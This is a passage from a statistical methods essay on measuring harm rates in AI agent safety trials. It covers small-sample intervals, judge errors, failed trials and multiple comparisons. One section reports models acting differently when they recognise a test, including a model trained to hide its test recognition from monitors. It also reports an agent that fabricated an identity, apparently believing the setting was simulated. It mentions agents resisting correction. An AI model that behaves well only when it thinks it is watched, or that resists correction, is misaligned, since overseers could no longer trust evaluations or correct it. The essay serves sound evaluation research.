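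A published harm rate of 0% doesn't give enough information for the rule of three, because it could mean 0 harmful trials in 100 or, after rounding, 4 in 1,000. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how developers report zero and near-zero results. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. In a Gemini report, the model had between 5 and 30 attempts at each challenge, and a challenge counted as a success if any attempt worked. Neither kind of count can be used as *n*, because the rule requires independent trials.

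### Intervals for zero or one harmful trial

The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes that the observed rate follows a normal distribution. If an agent takes no harmful actions in 100 trials, the observed rate and its standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the trials had proved the agent safe. Three trials with no harmful actions would give the same interval. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, has the same problem because every resample contains only safe trials.

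The Wilson interval avoids this by testing each possible true rate with the standard error that this rate implies, and keeping the rates that the data don't reject. The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, uses binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. A Bayesian analyst can start with a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After *k* harmful trials in *n*, the updated distribution is Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1), and its middle 95% is the interval. These are the two-sided 95% intervals:

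| Method | 0 harmful in 100 | 1 harmful in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% | −1.0% to 3.0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| Exact | 0% to 3.6% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.03% to 3.6% | 0.2% to 5.4% |

The last three methods nearly agree on the upper limit, the limit that matters most for safety. For zero harmful trials, this limit is higher than the 3.0% from the rule of three because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% in the upper tail rather than 5%. The Beta interval for zero harmful trials excludes a rate of exactly 0%, but only because it always cuts 2.5% off the lower end.

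Even a prior with little weight can greatly change the upper limit for a rare harm. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prior that counts for only two observations, so its weight in the estimated rate is 2/(*n* + 2) after *n* trials, or 2% after 100. The uniform prior has the same weight and an average rate of 50%. Centring a prior of that weight on 1% instead lowers the one-sided upper limit after 100 trials with no harmful actions from 2.9% to about 0.05%. Nearly all of that reassurance comes from the prior, so a team that reports a Bayesian limit for a cell with no harmful actions should also report its prior and show the limit under a uniform one.

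### Small samples and large ones

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods on simulated data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal formula for large samples.) They generated 80,000 datasets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, with true success rates drawn evenly from 0 to 100%, and counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true rate. The normal formula's intervals contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The Wilson and Beta intervals came close to 95% at every size, while the exact interval was wider than necessary.

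The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all true rates, and the normal formula is worst near 0 and 100%. If an agent's true harm rate is 1%, the normal interval from 100 trials contains that rate only 63% of the time, mainly because no harm occurs in 37% of such experiments and the interval then has zero width.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in related groups, such as several questions about one text. The standard correction for groups still gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals with the right coverage.

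Newer simulations mostly support the advice of Bowyer and colleagues for a single rate. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the Wilson interval for samples of 15 to 100 and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100. But for paired comparisons, he found that an older method by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method. The older method adds one imaginary pair in favour of each condition before applying the ordinary formula. If 100 pairs of trials contain no harm, it gives an interval for the mitigation effect of about −2.7 to +2.7 percentage points, whereas the ordinary formula alone gives an interval from zero to zero.

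The main reply is that simple methods work well enough for large tests. Wang, for example, used simple variance formulas on benchmarks with hundreds of questions and found that they agreed with the bootstrap and with a sign test. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal formula is usually adequate when its assumptions hold, but argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse in large samples, and that it is hard to know in advance how large a sample the normal formula needs.

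For rare harms, the number of harmful trials is a better guide to whether the normal interval is reliable than the total number of trials. With 20 harmful trials in 2,000, the normal interval is 0.6% to 1.4% and the Wilson interval is 0.6% to 1.5%, so the choice hardly matters. With no harmful trials in 2,000, the normal interval still contains only 0%.

### Two mitigations that both end near 1%

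Suppose a model does harm in 40 of 100 trials with no mitigation, 1 of 100 with mitigation A and 2 of 100 with mitigation B. Both mitigations clearly work, since each lowers the rate by almost 40 percentage points, give or take 10, but we can't tell from these trials which is better.

B's observed rate of harm is twice A's, but a single trial can change this ratio drastically. It would be 1 if one of B's two harmful trials had been safe, and infinite if A's only harmful trial had been safe. Zero counts are common. When both true rates are 1%, at least one of the two cells has no harmful trials in 60% of experiments. Some analysts add a small number to every count to avoid dividing by zero, but the ratio then depends on the number they choose. For counts of 0 and 2, adding a half to each gives a ratio of 5, and adding one gives 3.

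Bowyer and colleagues suggest drawing both rates from their Beta distributions many times and comparing them in each draw. With counts of 1 in 100 for A and 2 in 100 for B, the 95% interval for the ratio of B's rate to A's is about 0.2 to 14, so B could be several times safer than A or more than ten times as dangerous.

The 2,000 trials per cell in the invented experiment are still too few to distinguish mitigations A and B when harm is rare. If harm occurs in 16 trials (0.8%) with A and 24 (1.2%) with B, the ratio of B's rate to A's is 1.5, with an interval from 0.8 to 2.8. By the sample-size formula for independent trials, detecting a difference between true rates of 0.8% and 1.2% with 80% power takes about 9,700 trials per cell. Even when one mitigation has half the harm rate of the other, 0.5% against 1%, detecting the difference takes about 4,700.

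Pooling the 10 models gives each mitigation 20,000 trials, which is enough to compare the averages for these models and scenarios but not to rank the mitigations for any one model. At rates this low, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe trials would also roughly double both figures. On this evidence, it may be more sensible to treat the two mitigations as equally safe and choose the one that lets the models complete more useful work.

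### Many clean trials from few scenarios

The 2,000 clean trials in a cell put the harm rate below 0.15% only for the 20 scenarios tested. If 10% of all similar scenarios cause harm every time and the rest never do, a random draw of 20 will miss all the dangerous ones 12% of the time (0.9^20). Every trial will then be safe, whether the team runs each scenario once or 100 times.

For scenarios in general, the safe calculation is to put the number of scenarios into the formula in place of the number of trials. Twenty clean scenarios give an upper limit of 13.9%. This limit is valid however much the harm rate varies between scenarios, provided that the 20 are a random sample. It is often too pessimistic, because 100 repeats would reveal most scenarios in which the agent does harm only some of the time. But a clean cell contains no information about how harm is distributed between scenarios,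 so the team can't use its own data to justify a lower limit. Spreading the 2,000 trials over more scenarios lowers it directly:

| Scenarios | Repeats | Limit for the tested scenarios | Limit for similar scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.15% | 13.9% |
| 200 | 10 | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.15% | 0.15% |

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) shows how the choice of unit affects an upper limit calculated from a zero count. It found no false alarms among 20 physical components, which gave an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting the components separately in each operating regime gave 54 units and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper treats that figure as descriptive only. It also says that neither figure is a guarantee for untested kinds of component.

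Small changes in wording can greatly change harm rates. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes and estimated that it would give a harmful answer about once in a million attempts. They then tested 25 paraphrases. The worst one asked how xenophobic beliefs can be "most potently spread", and its estimated probability of a harmful answer was 19%, a risk that thousands of harmless answers to the original wording would not have revealed.

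### Estimating rates too low to observe

Measuring a very low rate by ordinary sampling takes many trials because the precision depends on how many harmful trials occur. A standard error of 10% of the rate requires about 100 harmful trials, which means running roughly 10,000 trials if the rate is 1%. If the rate is one in a billion, it means running about 100 billion, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

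Importance sampling can reduce the number of trials needed. Researchers make an unsafe version of the model that produces harmful responses more often, sample from it, and weight the results to correct for the change. If the original model produces a response *y* with probability *p*(*y*) and the unsafe version with probability *q*(*y*), each harmful response counts as *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*) instead of 1. For example, a harmful response with probability 1 in 10,000 in the original and 1 in 10 in the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of an event. The average over all samples is an unbiased estimate of the original model's harm rate, as long as the unsafe version can produce every harmful response that the original can.

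Angell and colleagues made their unsafe versions by altering models' internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They first showed that judging a model by a single answer to each request can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer was harmful for only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer when the model answered each 10,000 times at temperature 1. Importance sampling then matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. However, the accuracy of the lowest estimates is unknown, because they were checked against only 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which would contain about one harmful answer at that rate, and the comparison left out requests with none.

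Yang and colleagues tested much lower probabilities, using events whose true probability they could calculate, such as whether a particular token appears in a short text. For each event, they trained an unsafe version of the model, with a penalty for differing too much from the original. For events on GPT-2 Small with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, 95% of estimates from 128 samples after training were typically within a factor of 15 of the true value. Such estimates can distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but they couldn't rank two mitigations whose rates differ by half.

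The training also makes the method a poor choice for moderately rare harms. For one event with a probability of 0.26%, it used about 60 times as much computation as ordinary sampling. It needed less computation only once the probability fell to around 0.003%. An unsafe version can also fail to reproduce some of the original model's harmful behaviors, so the estimate will usually be too low, and the problem may not be visible in the samples. Both methods need access to the model's weights, and neither study tested long agent trials.

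Another approach extrapolates from the most dangerous requests in a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability *p* that each request would produce a given harmful output. They converted each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extending the line to a share of 1 in 90,000 predicts the score of the most dangerous of 90,000 requests.

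In tests that used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of 10 of the true probability. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests underestimated the probability 72% of the time.

These forecasts can work even when no sampled output is harmful, because the researchers could usually calculate the probability of a specific harmful output directly from the model. A team whose only data are 2,000 agent trials, all of them safe, has no such probabilities to fit a line to. The method also assumes that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution, which is doubtful when attackers adapt or customers find new uses for an agent.

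### From the simulation to real use

If every real task were like the simulated ones, a limit of 0.15% would allow up to 1,500 harmful actions a day from an agent that performs a million tasks daily. Most real tasks are probably safer, because researchers write scenarios to tempt the agent. If only 1% of real tasks contain a similar temptation, those tasks would cause at most 15 harmful actions a day. But this calculation requires an estimate of how common the temptations are, which the trials don't provide, and it leaves out harm in the other 99% of tasks. The scenarios could also miss some hazards entirely. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives limits on the risk from agents in multi-step tasks, warns that the limits depend on assumptions about applying test results to real use, and that the audits do not test those assumptions.

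Replaying real conversations can make a test more typical of real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that began with GPT-5.2 and used the results to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release. The predictions were more accurate than rates from deliberately challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories of disallowed content. But when a category's rate changed little between models, assuming that the old rate would continue was often better.

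The study's largest error was for a behaviour called calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common after release as predicted. To find the causes of such errors, the study also had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations from after the release. Because this replay didn't rely on an older model's conversations, any remaining gap between it and real use must come from the testing environment, such as tools that behave differently. Developers can only make this check after release, so it can improve the next forecast but can't inform the decision to release the model.

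## Scoring errors, failed trials and models that recognise the test

A judge's mistakes, trials that fail before the agent has done anything, and models that behave well because they recognise a test all distort the measured harm rates, however many trials a team runs. Any of these can make a mitigation look better or worse than it is.

### How judge errors change an effect

A judge's sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly harmful trials that it flags as harmful. Its specificity (Sp) is the share of truly safe trials that it passes as safe. If the true harmful-action rate is *p*, the judge correctly flags a share *p* × Se of all trials and wrongly flags a share (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp). The team therefore observes a rate of

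*q* = *p* × Se + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and mitigation A lowers the true rate from 40% to 2%. In the control condition, the judge correctly flags 36% of trials and wrongly flags 3%, or 39% in total. Under the mitigation, it correctly flags 1.8% and wrongly flags 4.9%, or 6.7% in total. The measured reduction is therefore 83% instead of the true 95%, and nearly three-quarters of the trials flagged under the mitigation are false alarms.

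Scoring errors distort the risk difference less. The observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, a quantity called Youden's J. Here J is 0.85, so the true fall of 38 points appears as 32.3. If J is positive and the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions, its errors can shrink a difference but can't create or reverse one.

Two judges with the same J can still give very different relative reductions. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 would show a fall from 44% to 11.7%, or 73%, while one with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 1 would show a fall from 34% to 1.7%, the correct 95%. When harm is rare, as it is for many recent models, false alarms cause most of the scoring error. They also hide differences between good mitigations. With the original judge, true rates of 2% and 1% appear as 6.7% and 5.9%, so a mitigation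 with half the harm looks only slightly better.

Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, found a similar pattern in a different kind of test. They ranked seven methods for estimating how confident a language model is in its answers to factual questions, first with people deciding which answers were correct and then with automated judges. A judge's overall quality only roughly predicted how much its errors distorted the ranking, and the best methods lost the most. Under poor judges, the best method often ranked between fourth and sixth. These effects may differ in size in agent safety trials, but they are a good reason to check a judge within the comparison it will score. Of the 61 papers Ilia and Aziz found using automated judges in their field, only 14 had done even the simplest check, comparing the judge with people.

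### Correcting the rate with human labels

If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can solve the equation for *p*. The result is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for model judges:

*p* = (*q* + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

An observed rate of 6.7% becomes (0.067 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85, or 2%.

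In practice, the team has to estimate the error rates from trials that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate. With *n* scored trials, *m*₁ labelled harmful trials and *m*₀ labelled safe ones, it is

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + *p*² × Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

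For a cell of 2,000 independent trials with an observed rate of 6.7%, the corrected rate of 2% would have a standard error of 0.7 points if the scorer's error rates were known exactly. Estimating those error rates from 100 labelled safe trials and 100 labelled harmful ones raises the standard error to 2.6 points, which gives an interval from 0 to about 7%. Narrowing the interval to 2 points on either side takes roughly 1,000 labelled safe trials. Labelling more harmful trials would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. At a true rate of 40%, labelling more safe trials and labelling more harmful ones would help about equally.

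Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 1,000 scored responses, 200 labelled ones and a mediocre judge (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7). For most true rates, the uncorrected interval almost never contained the true rate. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

The correction doesn't work when the judge flags very little. If the judge flags 4% of trials and its false-alarm rate is 5%, the formula gives a negative harm rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a customer-service judge that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure and flagged nothing in one batch. A near-zero rate from such a judge still gives a useful upper limit on harm if the team knows the judge's sensitivity, so the paper goes a little too far in concluding that the rate is uninformative. With no flags in 2,000 independent trials, the flagged rate is below 0.15%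 by the rule of three, so with a sensitivity of 20% the harm rate is below 0.75%, five times the limit for a perfect judge.

### When the mitigation changes the judge's errors

All of this assumes the judge makes the same errors in both conditions. A mitigation can break that assumption by changing how agents write. For example, a safety paragraph might lead an agent to add a cautious sentence before doing what it would have done anyway.

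Suppose mitigation A does nothing and the true rate is 40% in both conditions, but the new wording lowers the judge's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.70. The observed rate falls from 39% to 31%. With 2,000 independent trials in each condition, this false effect of 8 points is more than five times its standard error. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the control condition's error rates enlarges it to 9.4 points.

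Changes in sensitivity of this size do occur. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), researchers had a language model rewrite responses in other styles, which made almost no difference to human judgements. A storytelling style raised the share of harmful responses that three safety judges missed by 24, 20 and 12 percentage points. Bullet points slightly improved the judges' accuracy. *Style Over Substance* (2026) added a single decorative sentence to responses and changed 8% to 20% of the verdicts of some judges. It recommends publishing this flip rate next to every safety score. The instructions to the judge matter too. According to *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), rewording them moved the measured harm rate by up to 24.2 points. A team can at least keep those instructions fixed across conditions, whereas it can't stop a mitigation from changing the agent's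 style. (Scoring by keywords can even reverse a finding, as the next section explains.)

Some mitigations also produce more trials that are hard to score. The *International Joint Testing Exercise* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) compared two judge models with human annotators on agents' responses to fraud and data-leak tasks. The judges disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 41% of trials, depending on the language, usually because the judges were too lenient. One common disagreement was over agents that started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question, which the annotators counted as partial compliance but some judges passed. A mitigation that tells agents to stop and ask would produce many more of these trials, so a lenient judge would exaggerate its benefit.

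*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a shared correction can distort a comparison. Fiedler compared two AI models on biology questions with known answers, using a third model as the judge. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The judge's J was only 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates put the first model 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections avoided this false certainty, but the interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler compared models rather than mitigations, but the same algebra applies to two conditions. He recommends reporting J for each side of the comparison and the difference between the two values, all with intervals.

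### Blinded labels from every condition

The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of trials from every condition. The team should mix the conditions together and hide the system prompt, the model's name, the judge's verdict and any quotation of the safety paragraph in the agent's reasoning. Two people should label each trial independently, since they will sometimes disagree. The sample has to include trials that the judge passed, because labelling only the flagged ones shows how many are false alarms but not how much harm the judge missed.

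These samples may be too small to show that the judge's error rates are equal across conditions. With 40 harmful trials from each condition and a sensitivity near 90%, a difference in sensitivity has to be about 13 percentage points to be statistically significant. Even 40 harmful trials are hard to find under an effective mitigation. If 2% of trials are harmful, a random sample of 200 contains about four.

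Using the labels to estimate each rate directly is often better. PPI++, the method that worked best in Fiedler's tests, starts with the harm rate that people found in a random sample of a condition's trials. It then compares how often the judge flagged trials in that sample and overall. If the judge flagged an unusually large share of the sample, PPI++ lowers the estimate, but by less when the judge is worse. Because each condition has its own sample, the judge's errors don't need to match across conditions.

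For the fall from 40% to 2%, human labels on 200 trials per condition would give a standard error of 3.6 points on their own. Using PPI++ to combine them with the judge's verdicts on all 2,000 trials would reduce it to about 2.2. But in Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but estimated its size at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, with an interval that excluded the true value.

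### Four judges on the same trials

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in 1,072 simulated workplace scenarios, each with two versions of the system prompt, for 25,728 trials in total. In a typical scenario, an agent prepares a building permit while a second model, playing a user, presses it to ignore a missing fire inspection. The "Trust" prompt told the agent that it was trusted to work independently. The "Warning" prompt told it that actions outside normal operations were prohibited and that it must consider the risks of its actions. Most models had a lower unsafe rate with the Warning prompt than with the Trust prompt. But the Trust prompt isn't a neutral control, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of the warning alone, as in Cartagena and Teixeira's test.

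Four judge models scored the trials, and most pairs of judges agreed on more than 85% of them, but the disagreements were concentrated in certain kinds of risk. Two of the 16 categories, resisting correction and leaving too little evidence for an audit, had relatively low unsafe rates when GPT-5.4 was the judge but rates of about 85% when Llama-4-Maverick was. Llama-4-Maverick also judged the two Claude models unsafe in 84% and 88% of the correction trials, although their average unsafe rate over all categories and judges was below 10%. A team testing a mitigation against resisting correction could therefore measure a low or a very high baseline unsafe rate, depending on the judge.

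Jia and colleagues also had four people, working in pairs, label 160 trials without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts. Members of a pair agreed with each other on 80.0% of trials, and individual labels matched GPT-5.4's verdict in 78.1% of comparisons. GPT-5.4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, which suggests that many of these trials are hard to classify. The 160 trials were split evenly between the two prompts, but the published agreement rates combine them, so they don't show whether GPT-5.4 made more mistakes under one prompt.

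A simpler measure in the same study counts trials in which the agent called a tool defined in advance as unsafe. Its results matched the model judges' verdicts on 81% to 85% of trials. It misses harm that doesn't involve an unsafe tool, such as ignoring a supervisor, but an agent can't change the result by phrasing things more carefully. If a mitigation lowers the rate based on the judges' verdicts but not the rate of unsafe tool calls, the team should read some of the transcripts before accepting the effect.

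### Timeouts, refusals and broken tools

Some trials end without a clear answer because the agent runs out of time, a tool breaks or a file is missing. Suppose that mitigation A is a checker that slows the agent down, so that more trials time out:

| | Harmful | Safe | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| Mitigation A | 32% | 48% | 20% |

The measured effect depends on how the team counts the failed trials. These are the results with 2,000 independent trials in each condition:

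| Failed trials count as | No mitigation | Mitigation A | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 40% | 32% | −8 (−11 to −5) |
| Harmful | 45% | 52% | +7 (+4 to +10) |
| Missing | 42% | 40% | −2 (−5 to +1) |

The same trials can show a significant benefit, significant harm or no clear effect. If the team assumes nothing about what would have happened in the failed trials, the effect could be anywhere from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 12.

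Counting failed trials as safe makes sense if the team wants to know how often the deployed agent will do harm, and the agent will time out as often in use as it did in the trials. It's misleading if the company plans to fix the timeouts. Excluding failed trials gives the right answer only if failure is unrelated to what the agent would have done, which is doubtful when harmful trials take more steps than safe ones. Rerunning failed trials until they finish has the same weakness. Counting them as harmful is rarely accurate, but it can show that a mitigation's benefit remains even in the worst case.

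Refusals differ from failed trials because the agent has made a choice. Refusing a harmful request is safe behaviour, while refusing harmless work counts against usefulness.

How to treat a failed trial depends partly on its cause. If a server crashed, the team can rerun the trial, as long as it applies the same rule to every condition. If the agent wrote a malformed command, the failure is part of its behaviour. A trial that reaches the step limit is harder to classify, because it might have turned harmful later. Jia and colleagues repeated 180 trials with a limit of ten turns instead of four, and the share of unsafe trials rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. The increase is only 11 trials and may be partly chance, but it suggests that short trials miss some harm.

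### Technical failures in the joint testing exercise

The January 2026 report of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science shows how much technical failures can obscure test results. Government institutes from several countries tested two models as agents in nine languages, with 156 tasks for each combination of model and language. Some tasks were malicious, and others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a password hidden in a list of posts to publish.

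The average pass rates were about 46% for one model and 23% for the other, but a trial that didn't pass wasn't necessarily harmful. On harmless tasks, an agent failed if it refused or couldn't operate its tools. In English, execution failed on about 30% of these tasks. Annotators marked some trials as impossible to assess, and these also lowered the pass rate because they stayed in the denominator. The model with the lower pass rate may have been less careful, less competent or both.

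According to the report, these failures made it hard to predict how safely the agents would behave once they became more capable. For example, an agent that can't send an email has no opportunity to leak a password in it. The exercise also ran each combination of model and language only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between languages. The institutes noticed that agents sometimes complied with one task and refused a similar one for no obvious reason.

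A second part of the exercise tested hacking skills, with ten attempts at each task. One prompt named a file "encrypt.txt" that was really called "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Another task needed a download that the test machine couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time. On the harder set of tasks, one model ran out of its token budget in about 81% of its failures, while the other often gave up long before the limit. Doubling the first model's budget barely improved its results, so the limit wasn't the problem. A safety team that treated timeouts as missing data and giving up as safe behaviour would be scoring these two models by different rules.

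A team should therefore record the cause of every failed trial, publish the counts for each condition and calculate the effect under all three rules. If the conclusion depends on which rule is used, fixing the environment will probably be more useful than running more trials.

### How recognising a test can imitate a mitigation effect

A model may notice that an office is simulated and behave better because it expects to be checked. Suppose a model does harm in 40% of trials when it believes the situation is real and in 5% when it recognises a test. In the control condition it recognises the test 10% of the time, so its harm rate is 36.5%. Adding a safety paragraph raises recognition to 60% and has no other effect, so the harm rate falls to 19%. The paragraph would seem to prevent almost half of the harm, but it would prevent none in a real office that the model never mistakes for a test.

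The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reviews several experiments. In one, by Schoen and colleagues (2025), reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions, so some of the apparent benefit of training against scheming may have come from models recognising the test. In another, adding or removing such reasoning had little effect on open-weight models' benchmark answers. The review also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

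Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In the joint testing exercise, an agent created a false identity and used it to apply for a social security number, while remarking that such simulations should be used responsibly. It may have gone ahead because it thought nothing was real. A mitigation that made the test more obvious to such an agent could look harmful.

A model's behaviour may also depend on the type of test it suspects. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found that Qwen3-32B complied with the request 24 to 46 points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries. Inserting sentences that expressed these suspicions into its reasoning moved compliance in the expected direction for 10 of 11 sentences, so the suspicion itself seems to influence the behaviour. Two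 conditions in which a model recognises the test equally often could therefore still differ in the type of test it suspects.

### How researchers measure recognition

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to check whether a model recognised a test: asking the model, searching its written reasoning for remarks about testing, and looking for signs of recognition in its internal activity.

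Asking a model afterwards whether it was being tested and counting its unprompted mentions of testing can give opposite results. The UK's AI Security Institute compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the share of trials in which the model mentioned testing unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A team that only searched the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

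Asking a model whether it thought it was being tested may prompt a suspicion that it didn't have during the trial. A model that often answers "yes" may also do so about real conversations, so researchers need to ask the same question in those to find the false-alarm rate.

Searching a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test requires a careful definition of what counts. *Value Leakage* (2026) scores awareness from 1 to 7 and doesn't count reasoning about the model's own policies unless the model connects it to being tested. This exclusion is essential when the mitigation is a policy paragraph, because agents will discuss the paragraph whether or not they suspect a test. The strength of the suspicion also matters. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 was occasionally unsure whether it was in a safety evaluation but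 rarely certain.

Methods that read a model's internal activity are not yet reliable. Heidari and colleagues found a signal in each of six open-weight models that distinguished test questions from real users' prompts better than chance, but its strength on a particular prompt was almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned being tested. The signal might reflect recognition that the model does not mention, or only the different style of benchmark questions.

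Donnelly and colleagues tested whether such methods can detect silent recognition. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to print the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, but not to mention this in its reasoning. The presence or absence of the symbol gave them a label for every response. They then tried 10 simple classifiers, 22 measures that translate internal activity into words, and a model trained to answer questions about another model's activity, but none reliably predicted the symbol.

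We may not learn much about agent trials from this test. In a set of simulated office scenarios, the trained model printed the symbol in only 0.2% of responses, and in 0.4% when its prompt said it was being evaluated. The original model mentioned a test-like purpose in 13.5% of its responses to the same scenarios. The symbol worked much better on direct harmful requests, where telling the model about the evaluation raised its use from 5.0% to 94.3% on one benchmark.

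### When the mitigation text suggests a test

A safety paragraph can itself make an agent suspect that it is being tested, particularly if the paragraph mentions monitoring. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) uses a series of notes that could help to separate the effect of mentioning monitoring from the effect of suspecting a test. One note states that responses are logged to improve the service, another that an AI safety team reviews the logs, and a third that the conversation is a formal safety evaluation. The study adds the notes to harmful requests in six languages and measures how much each one changes the refusal rate.

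A team could add the same notes to its control trials, which have no mitigation. If an agent does harm in 40% of these trials and the rate stays at 40% when a note announces a safety evaluation, recognising a test is unlikely to explain why the mitigation works. If the announcement lowers the rate to 10%, recognition could explain the mitigation's effect, though the mitigation might still be working as intended.

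Leaving out every trial in which the agent mentions testing doesn't solve the problem of test recognition, because agents can recognise a test without mentioning it. It can also bias the comparison, because the mitigation may change which trials remain. If the mitigation mainly makes the most cautious agents suspicious, removing their trials would make it look less effective than it is.

Even a proven link between the mitigation and test recognition would not show whether the mitigation works in deployment. The deployed agent will read the same mitigation paragraph, so if that paragraph alone makes it suspect a test, it may behave just as well in a real office, although the effect might fade if the agent learned that nobody was checking. If the agent becomes suspicious only when the paragraph appears alongside an implausible set of emails, the effect would disappear in deployment. Replaying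 real tasks with the mitigation could distinguish these cases, but harm in ordinary tasks is usually rare, so the team would need far more trials to detect a difference.

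## Many comparisons and choices made after seeing the data

The invented experiment compares two mitigations with the control on each of 10 models, which makes 20 significance tests. If neither mitigation has any effect, each test still has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the team should expect one significant result on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The figure drops to about 61% because the two mitigations share a control cell on each model, which makes their tests slightly correlated. A finding that mitigation A works on one model could therefore easily be due to chance.

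### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result is significant only if its P value is 0.0025 or less. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, but it misses many real effects.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real effects. The analyst sorts the *m* P values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Every result before that point is significant.

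The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient. It compares the *k*th smallest P value with 0.05 × *k*/*m*, finds the last one that passes, and counts that result and all those above it in the list as significant. This is how the two methods treat the same mitigation on five models:

| Model | P value | Holm threshold | Significant | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
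| 1 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.0167 | No | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.025 | No | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.050 | No | 0.05 | No |

Four of the results are significant without any correction, three with Benjamini-Hochberg, two with Holm and one with Bonferroni.

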